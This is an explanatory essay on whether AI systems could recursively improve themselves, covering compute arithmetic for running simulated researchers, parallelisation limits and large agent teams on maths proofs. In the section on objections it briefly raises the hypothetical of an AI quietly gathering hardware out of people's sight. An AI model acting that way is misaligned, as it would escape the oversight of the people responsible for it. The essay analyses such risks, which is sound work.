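# Simulated researchers, added hardware and the halting problem: what could expand or limit an AI's self-improvement

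## The argument, the two objections and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

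Good's machine starts out cleverer than any person. A more recent form of the argument relies less on genius and more on numbers and speed. The forum post *Intelligence explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which an existing language model, Llama 3 405B, is slightly better than people at research. A government could spend $300 billion on a million machines to run it, each thinking at least 100 times as fast as a person by the post's estimate. In one calendar year, the machines could do a century of work by a million researchers, spending the first ninety years improving their own minds and the last ten on whatever problem their owner cared about. The factor of 100 is a rough estimate, based on comparing the 150,000 pages of text that each machine could produce in a day with a guess that a person's daily thoughts would fill 1,000 at most.

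As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI system can do the work of a researcher who improves AI systems.
2. Its operators can copy it and run the copies fast, for long periods.
3. The copies' labour yields better algorithms.
4. Better algorithms, together with any added chips, support more researchers or better ones.
5. The gains continue, because the larger or better workforce goes on to find further improvements.

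Premises 1 to 4 describe one pass through a loop, and all four could be true even if the fifth is false. Yudkowsky (2013) describes such a world in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and calls it an "intelligence fizzle". In that world, people can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies accomplish only a little more than one does.

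### How an AI system is made and run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Chips do three kinds of work: training, experiments and running the model. In training, a program processes an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Experiments are smaller trials, often short training runs, that test whether an idea should be used in the next large run. Running the model, or inference, means computing its outputs without changing the weights. This includes both answering a customer's question and doing a day's work as a simulated researcher.

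Serving paying customers, training new models and doing research compete for the same data centres. In Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the more capacity goes to customers, the less remains for training and research, at least in the short term.

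AI research needs human work as well as chips, and premise 1 is about how much of that work an AI can take over. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and collect data.

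For the engineering half the evidence is strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company gives each new version of its model Claude: take some code that trains a small AI and make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to 4 times. (The size of the multiple depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, so the comparison matters more than the number.)

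The evidence on the scientific half is less clear. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. To test judgement, the company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the way the company picked the sample explains a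 large part of the 64% figure. Anthropic concluded that no system could yet develop its successor alone.

Premise 1 has much weaker consequences if it holds for most of the work rather than all of it. If an AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the project would take a tenth as long, and no further improvement in the AI's share would help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on expected it to hold back AI research. Others thought that faster progress would soon automate the remaining work too, and the group reached no consensus.

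A simulated researcher is a running copy of an AI system that does a human researcher's work. The name can mislead, because the system need not simulate a brain. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, and making one would require scanning the brain first. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy of such emulations in 1998 and concluded that it would double in size within months. Yudkowsky distinguishes that result from Good's thesis because Hanson's model includes nobody smarter than the people already alive.

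The distinction matters for premise 1. An emulation of a good researcher would be a good researcher by definition, whereas an AI system has to be tested on each task and may be superhuman at one and poor at the next. But AI systems, unlike emulations, already exist. Copying one requires only a second set of chips on which to load the same weights, not a scanner, and its makers can change those weights and the code that trains them.

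### Effective compute, and what copies do to it

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 chips and finds a training method that reaches the same level of ability with half the computation. It can now do what would have taken 2,000 chips before, so its effective compute has doubled. If it then buys 500 more chips, its effective compute rises to the equivalent of 1,500 × 2 = 3,000 chips using the old method.

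The Hindustan Times article gives a real example of premise 3, on a model far smaller than those the leading companies train. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, had cut the training time of a small chatbot, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, to just over two hours on eight chips. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which after a week had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes. That is an improvement of 18%, which means that eight chips were doing the work of nearly ten. None of the agent's changes was new to the field, but Karpathy had missed them.

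A single multiplier is a simplification. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute in the same way but gives two reasons for caution. First, some better algorithms help more when more computing power is used. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. Second, better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for much of the measured progress. The article's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold.

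Efficiency in training also differs from efficiency in running. A cheaper training method lets a laboratory build a better model with the chips it has, while a cheaper way of running the model lets the same chips carry more simulated researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the relation for the second case as

L = C × A,

where L is the amount of AI labour, C the computing power devoted to research and A the efficiency with which the AI runs.

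The right-hand side has no term for copying because copies use computing power without adding any. A laboratory with 1,000 chips might be able to run 10,000 simulated researchers at human speed. Once those researchers fill the chips, starting another 10,000 either halves everyone's speed or displaces some other use, such as training. In a year the laboratory gets 10,000 researcher-years of work. If that work produces nothing useful, the laboratory starts the next year with the same chips, the same algorithms and room for the same 10,000 researchers. If the work produces a way to run each researcher on half the computation, there is room for 20,000. If it instead earns enough to buy 500 more chips, there is room for 15,000. Effective compute rises only in the last two cases.

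*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop can run without new factories, so a chip shortage does not stop it directly.

### The two objections

LaForge (2023), in *Runaway AI not likely*, a message to a mailing list about future technology, raises versions of both objections. The first rests on Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. According to the objection, an AI therefore cannot tell in general which changes to its own code are improvements and which would trap it in an endless loop. This challenges premise 3, and also premise 5, because a workforce that cannot tell good changes from bad ones has no reliable improvements to build on.

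The second objection is that chips come from a slow physical supply chain, which more thinking can do little to speed up. This limits both the chips added in premise 4 and the number of copies in premise 2, but it leaves open how much an AI could gain from better algorithms on existing chips. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the things that might set the pace of AI progress. LaForge's concern about hardware is instead that an AI could hardly gather so much of it unnoticed, which would give people time to step in.

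LaForge uses the first objection to make a claim about the speed of self-improvement, not to rule it out. After citing the theorem, LaForge notes that testing and debugging take time and concludes that a runaway process is possible but unlikely. The claim that the theorem forbids self-improvement altogether is much stronger.

### Possible, accelerating, unlimited

Three claims tend to run together in this debate: that self-improvement is possible, that it accelerates, and that it has no limit.

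The laboratory's 10,000 simulated researchers might double the efficiency of their algorithms in the first year. If the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four, progress is slowing. If every doubling takes a year, growth is steady. If the second takes six months and the third takes three, growth is accelerating. The AI improves itself in all three cases, so showing that it can improve itself settles only the first claim.

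Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for different parts of this range. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and from gains that explode to gains that fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful when speed and limits are in dispute. The term also covers more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes arrangements of AI agents, people and automated tests, but cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show a sustained process.

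Good went too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it may not if improvements get harder to find or a scarce input holds up the loop. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. They roughly estimate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents appeared has been about 9%, and it has been rising. Neither number is firm, because the calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, but on these estimates the loop exists and does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

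It also matters what is supposed to grow. The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* considers growth in the general intelligence of AI systems. In many economic models, only efficiency grows, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that these models describe an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same quality. They may understate what is possible, because an AI workforce could also work on making its members smarter.

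On the third claim, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before. Hardly anyone expects this. Each trip around the loop takes some time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gain per trip. People who use such equations generally mean that the curve fits for a while and then flattens, perhaps many orders of magnitude above where it began. Premise 5 requires only that, so a proof that the gains must eventually end would not refute it unless they ended early. The chip objection concerns the second claim and how soon the curve flattens. The halting objection, in its strongest form, contradicts the first claim.

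## How many simulated researchers a stock of chips can run, and how fast

Copies and speed draw on the same chips. If one simulated researcher at human speed needs computing power c, one that thinks s times as fast does s times as much computing each second and needs c × s. A population of N needs N × c × s. Setting that equal to the computing power available, C, gives

N = C ÷ (c × s).

The multiple s is the serial speed, or how fast one simulated researcher thinks compared with a person. The formula can also be written N × s = C ÷ c, so the chips determine the total amount of labour, and their owner chooses how to split it between the number of researchers and their speed. Chips that can run 10,000 researchers at human speed can instead run 1,000 at ten times human speed, and either group does 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. The split matters because some discoveries depend on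 earlier ones. In one calendar year the fast group can take ten years' worth of successive steps, while the slow group can take only one year's worth, and extra researchers working in parallel add less and less.

### A worked example

The difficult number is c, because it requires a definition of human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used prices to avoid part of this problem. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and valued each at about $1 an hour. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. GPT-4 Turbo then cost three cents per thousand tokens, and at that price the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the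 chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left enough for 100 million.

The same method works with figures for 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million chips online by the end of that year. Suppose it has one million, each worth $2 an hour. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*.

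- Value of the chips' time: 1,000,000 × $2 = $2 million an hour.
- Output: $2 million ÷ $50 per million tokens = 40 billion tokens an hour.
- Population at human speed: 40 billion ÷ 6,000 = about 6.7 million.
- Population at ten times human speed: about 670,000.

This calculation uses every chip, leaving none for customers or training. But list prices include a profit margin, so the chips could probably produce more tokens than calculated.

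A much bigger problem is the 6,000 tokens. At Astra's price they cost 30 cents, and an hour of an AI agent's work costs far more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, a workday being eight hours of continuous running. Dividing one figure by the other gives about $420 per workday, or $53 an hour. At that rate, $2 million an hour pays for only 38,000 agents. (The division is rough. The spending figure is a median and the running time is probably an average. A tenth of researchers spent $23,000 a day or more, so the average cost of an agent-hour may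 well be higher.)

Agents cost so much because they write far more than 100 tokens a minute, and rereading files and their own earlier work adds to the bill. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would count as 60 people on Aschenbrenner's scale. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, finds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. If "several" means four, the 38,000 agents supply the labour of about 150,000 people. That would still be far more than any AI company's research staff, but it is less than a fortieth of the 6.7 million estimated from the token count.

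### One fast stream or many slow ones

The thought experiment with Llama 3 405B has the same problem with speed. Each of its $300,000 machines has sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips and produces about 1,000 tokens a second, the rate on which the forum post's factor of 100 is based. That factor measures thinking speed only if all the tokens belong to one train of thought. A machine that serves ten users at 100 tokens a second each also produces 1,000 tokens a second, but each user's answer still arrives at only 100 tokens a second.

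A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so the model cannot ordinarily start on the hundredth until it has finished the ninety-ninth. For every token, the chips have to read the model's weights out of memory. This puts a ceiling on the speed of a single stream:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights,

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can read per second. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so sixteen of them can read about 77. Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes in a compressed form with one byte each. The ceiling is therefore about 95 tokens a second, or 190 with compression, and delays in passing data between the chips lower it further. With ordinary generation, 1,000 tokens a second on this machine must be the total for at least five streams.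 Serving many streams is efficient because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to all of them.

If a person thinks 1,000 pages a day, as the post assumes, one stream at the ceiling thinks 16 to 33 times as fast as a person. The million machines could still do as much work in total, but as five to ten million researchers working for 16 to 33 years rather than one million working for a century or more. Aschenbrenner's guess for human thought is lower, at 100 tokens a minute, which would make the same stream 57 to 114 times as fast as a person. So the factor of 100 could be right for a single stream, but the post's calculation does not establish it.

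Engineers can raise the ceiling with models that use only part of their weights for each token, which leaves less to read. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip company Cerebras, which keeps weights in memory on the processor, reported 969 tokens a second for a single user of the 405-billion-weight Llama model in November 2024. So the post's speed is physically possible for one stream, but on different, scarcer hardware.

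Speed usually costs extra, so c rises with s. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that customers can run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price per token. A copy in this mode uses 2.5 times as many tokens an hour, so it costs five times as much to run. A fixed budget then pays for a fifth as many copies, which together do half the labour. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode doubles both speed and price per token, so the same budget pays for a quarter as many copies, which again do half the labour.

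Aschenbrenner uses AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's rule for the same trade, which is that an operator can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. By this rule, one copy running 2.5 times as fast replaces about four copies, compared with five at Anthropic's prices. Aschenbrenner concludes that the 2027 chips could run a million researchers at 100 times human speed, assuming each started at five times human speed. But this seems to count the starting speed twice. If the chips can do the work of 100 million people and each copy already works five times as fast as a person, there are only 20 million copies to trade. The rule then leaves about 220,000 copies at 100 times human speed.

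An agent can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. METR says this is a large part of why agents finish faster than people: they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with 75 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. But faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

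### How the published populations compare

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, starts by defining an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. Forethought chose those numbers to make the scenario concrete and did not derive them from a stock of chips. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 copies.

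The paper also describes how a large burst of progress might raise effective compute a millionfold and end with 30 million copies running at 120 times human speed. The number of copies multiplied by their speed would rise only 4,000-fold. The rest of the gain would go into making each copy more capable, since more capable models generally need more compute to run.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed (× human) | Labour, in people |
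|---|---|---|---|
| Llama thought experiment | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |
| Forethought's starting point, 1,000 staff | 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 |
| Forethought's later stage | 30 million | 120 | 3.6 billion |
| One million chips in 2026, from tokens | 6.7 million | 1 | 6.7 million |
| One million chips in 2026, from agents' cost | 38,000 | 4 | 150,000 |

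The estimates for 2026 assume that OpenAI gives all its chips to simulated researchers. It does not, and its actual population of them is much smaller. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Even October's figure of 5.7 per researcher, at four times human speed, would come to about 23 days of human work per day, including work that fails, which is far below Forethought's 900.

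### What a brain emulation would need

For a brain emulation, c depends on how much of the brain's detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimated that emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if each neuron can be modelled as a simple unit that fires pulses, and about 10²² if the electrical behaviour of each neuron's many parts must be modelled. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, instead estimated how much computing would match what the brain can do, whatever the method. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough.

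An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a million of them perform 10²¹. By the population formula, they could run a million minds at Carlsmith's figure or 1,000 of the simpler emulations. They could run only one of the more detailed emulations, at a tenth of human speed.

Those sums assume that someone has an emulation of a researcher's brain to run, and nobody is close to making one. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated it with very simple model neurons and correctly predicted which ones respond to taste and set off feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram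 also leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and a person's knowledge probably depends on those strengths.

### Whether a copy can do a researcher's work for long

The formula counts every running copy as a researcher, but whether a copy can do a researcher's work depends on the length and kind of task. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and an agent's "time horizon" is the length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The agent may finish much sooner than the expert, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent can keep working.

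By this measure, the length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would need to do them. Claude Mythos Preview later completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please! METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the abilities were becoming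 harder to measure as they grew.

METR's tasks are tidier than most research because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times also had little background on the project, like new hires. OpenAI instead looked at how agents handled real work from its own researchers. Agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

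Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's report with rates from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover single tasks and others cover broad categories.

| Work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
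| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam finds that agents required to succeed 80% of the time, instead of 50%, manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's figure on METR's benchmark is four hours. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an insider may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders take. Researchers may also save their harder problems for the agents. But four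 hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so insiders' greater speed would not explain the whole gap. Hong (2026) likewise found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work.

Failures add up over a long project. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task will complete ten in a row unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. If failures were pure chance and something could reliably pick out a success, using extra copies to make five tries at each task would raise the chance of finishing to over 60%, but take up to five times as much computing. Many failures are not chance, though. On METR's tasks of around two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so extra copies of that agent would not help with the third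 it always failed.

People also learn from spending years on a problem, but a running model's weights stay the same. It can keep what it learns only in notes or in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Digitalic describes an experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and look up earlier failed attempts. This reduces forgetting, but reading notes is a poor substitute for years of practice in a field.

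Large groups of agents can already sustain some long projects. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system. It coordinated more than 1,000 agents around the clock for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop. If all 1,000 ran throughout, they worked 192,000 hours in total, equal to nearly 100 years of full-time work for one person. Software suits this kind of effort unusually well because many agents can write separate parts, which can be tested quickly.

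Research at OpenAI still relies on people more than the hours alone suggest. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. But researchers value the agents highly. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports another poll in which 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

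The work of coming up with ideas has shifted to AI more slowly. The researchers who handled GPT-6 Astra's main training run credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

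## How much more research many copies produce

A million researchers working for one year put in as many hours as one researcher working for a million years, but they would learn much less. Many of them would have the same idea and test it separately, and a second successful test adds little to the first. Some work also has to wait, because nobody can design a follow-up experiment before seeing the first result. Somebody then has to read, check and combine their findings. The number of pairs who might need to talk to each other also grows faster than the number of researchers, from 45 pairs among ten colleagues to about 50 million among 10,000.

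### Two formulas for the pace of research

Amdahl's law describes the waiting. It applies to work that only one researcher can do at a time, just as it does to work that an AI has to leave to people. If N copies can share a fraction p of a project, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N).

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and copies can divide up 95 days of the work. A hundred copies finish that part in just under a day and the whole project in about six. Increasing the number to 10,000 cuts the divisible part to 14 minutes but saves less than a day overall, because the other five days of work remain. The project is then about 20 times faster than with one researcher.

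Economists usually use a power law instead, in which the pace of research is proportional to N^λ. The parallelisation exponent λ is 1 if twice the researchers make twice the progress, and 0 if extra researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies work at 10,000^0.5 = 100 times the pace of one. A million copies work at 1,000 times the pace, so in a year they make the progress that one researcher would make in 1,000 years. (The same exponent helps determine whether growth accelerates.)

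| Copies | Amdahl's law, 95% divisible | Power law, λ = 0.5 | Power law, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 17 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 631 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 15,800 |

The formulas give broadly similar answers for up to 100 copies but very different ones for a million, because Amdahl's law limits the possible speedup and the power law doesn't. A trial with a few dozen agents therefore can't show which formula to use for a very large number of copies.

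Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Economists find about the same range for teams of people. The agents' value may rise as companies get better at training models to work together.

A low λ favours fast copies over numerous ones. N copies running at s times human speed do research at s × N^λ times the pace of one person. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies at human speed work at 100 times that pace, while 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, which need the same chips, work at 316 times. Speed can be worth paying more for. On a fixed budget, switching to Fable 5.2's fast mode leaves a fifth as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast. This raises the pace of research by 12% if λ is 0.5 but lowers it by 19% if λ is 0.7. The break-even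 λ is about 0.57.

### Trammell's ceiling

If the power law held without limit, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers the factory hired, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

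Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results together. The research effort that counts is then

effective research effort = the smaller of R and P,

where R is the effort available and P is the most that current parallelisation technology can use. If today's tools could keep 5,000 agents usefully busy on a project, 5 million agents would get no more done. Better tools raise P, but developing them is itself research and faces the same limit.

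Suppose AI research would accelerate on its own if P were unlimited. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- P grows at least as fast as the available effort. The limit makes no lasting difference, and the usual prediction of an explosion stands.
- P grows more slowly than the available effort but faster than the technology that the research is improving. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
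- P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

AI research can't avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Training runs also contain long sequences of computations, each of which depends on the result of the one before. With more chips, a laboratory can do more runs at once, but each run takes just as long unless the technology improves.

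Trammell claims that the growth of P matters and that hardly anyone has studied it, but does not claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. Past growth rates provide little evidence about the growth of P because, in Trammell's view, researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them. An AI company that could suddenly run millions of copies might have more copies than ways to use them.

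### What copies share

Copies have advantages that human colleagues lack. A new copy has the same weights as the others and can start with the same context, so it doesn't need years of education or an introduction to the project. It can also read every other copy's code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts all this and expects the switch from people to AI to raise P a great deal, but only once. If the population keeps growing, it can still exceed the new ceiling.

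Copies with identical weights also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work in the shared code with exactly the same name. In another trial, each agent in a team had to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

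A standard result in statistics shows how costly this can be. If N copies estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent researchers. That is a hypothetical value, and the formula covers only judgements that the copies average, not work that they divide. But choosing which research direction looks promising is partly a judgement of this kind, and there a shared bias can send most of a large team the wrong way.

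Copies also don't automatically pool what each has learned. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favored the wrong choice, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so even the best groups pooled their facts imperfectly, though the gap between models suggests that abler ones do this much better.

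Copies share the same biases, so a small, varied team may do better than a large, uniform one. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with Einstein and Bohr working on it than with 100 copies of Einstein. But Trammell argues that developers can change a neural network far more easily than a brain, so further training could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied than any team of people. Operators can also get some variety just by giving copies different instructions.

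### What large teams of agents have done

OpenAI used groups of AI agents to work on a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff set some groups to prove that this can't happen and others to prove that it can. Agents could message each other within their group. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other prize problems, showed them that solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex to collect each group's best insights and shared these with the agents.

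The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. After 88 hours, counted from when the first agents started, it found a proof that the speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million for each of the 10,000. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

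It isn't clear how much the size of the team contributed. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the expense. At λ = 0.5, 1,000 agents would have needed about three times as long, or nearly 12 days. Brown attributed most of the result to the model itself and less than 10% to the agents working together.

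Anthropic used a much smaller team of agents for a different kind of task, writing out a version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. It then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build. The agents used the platform's shared map of mathematical statements and the links between them to decide what to prove next. They also usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the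 mathematics.

Anthropic later repeated the job with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens. The Russian site iXBT describes the run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). This time the agents did not have Prove2Me. One agent led the other 999, and within ten minutes it had set up a database for assigning tasks, sharing notes and recording finished work. This suggests that agents can sometimes build their own parallelisation technology very quickly, which bears on Trammell's ceiling.

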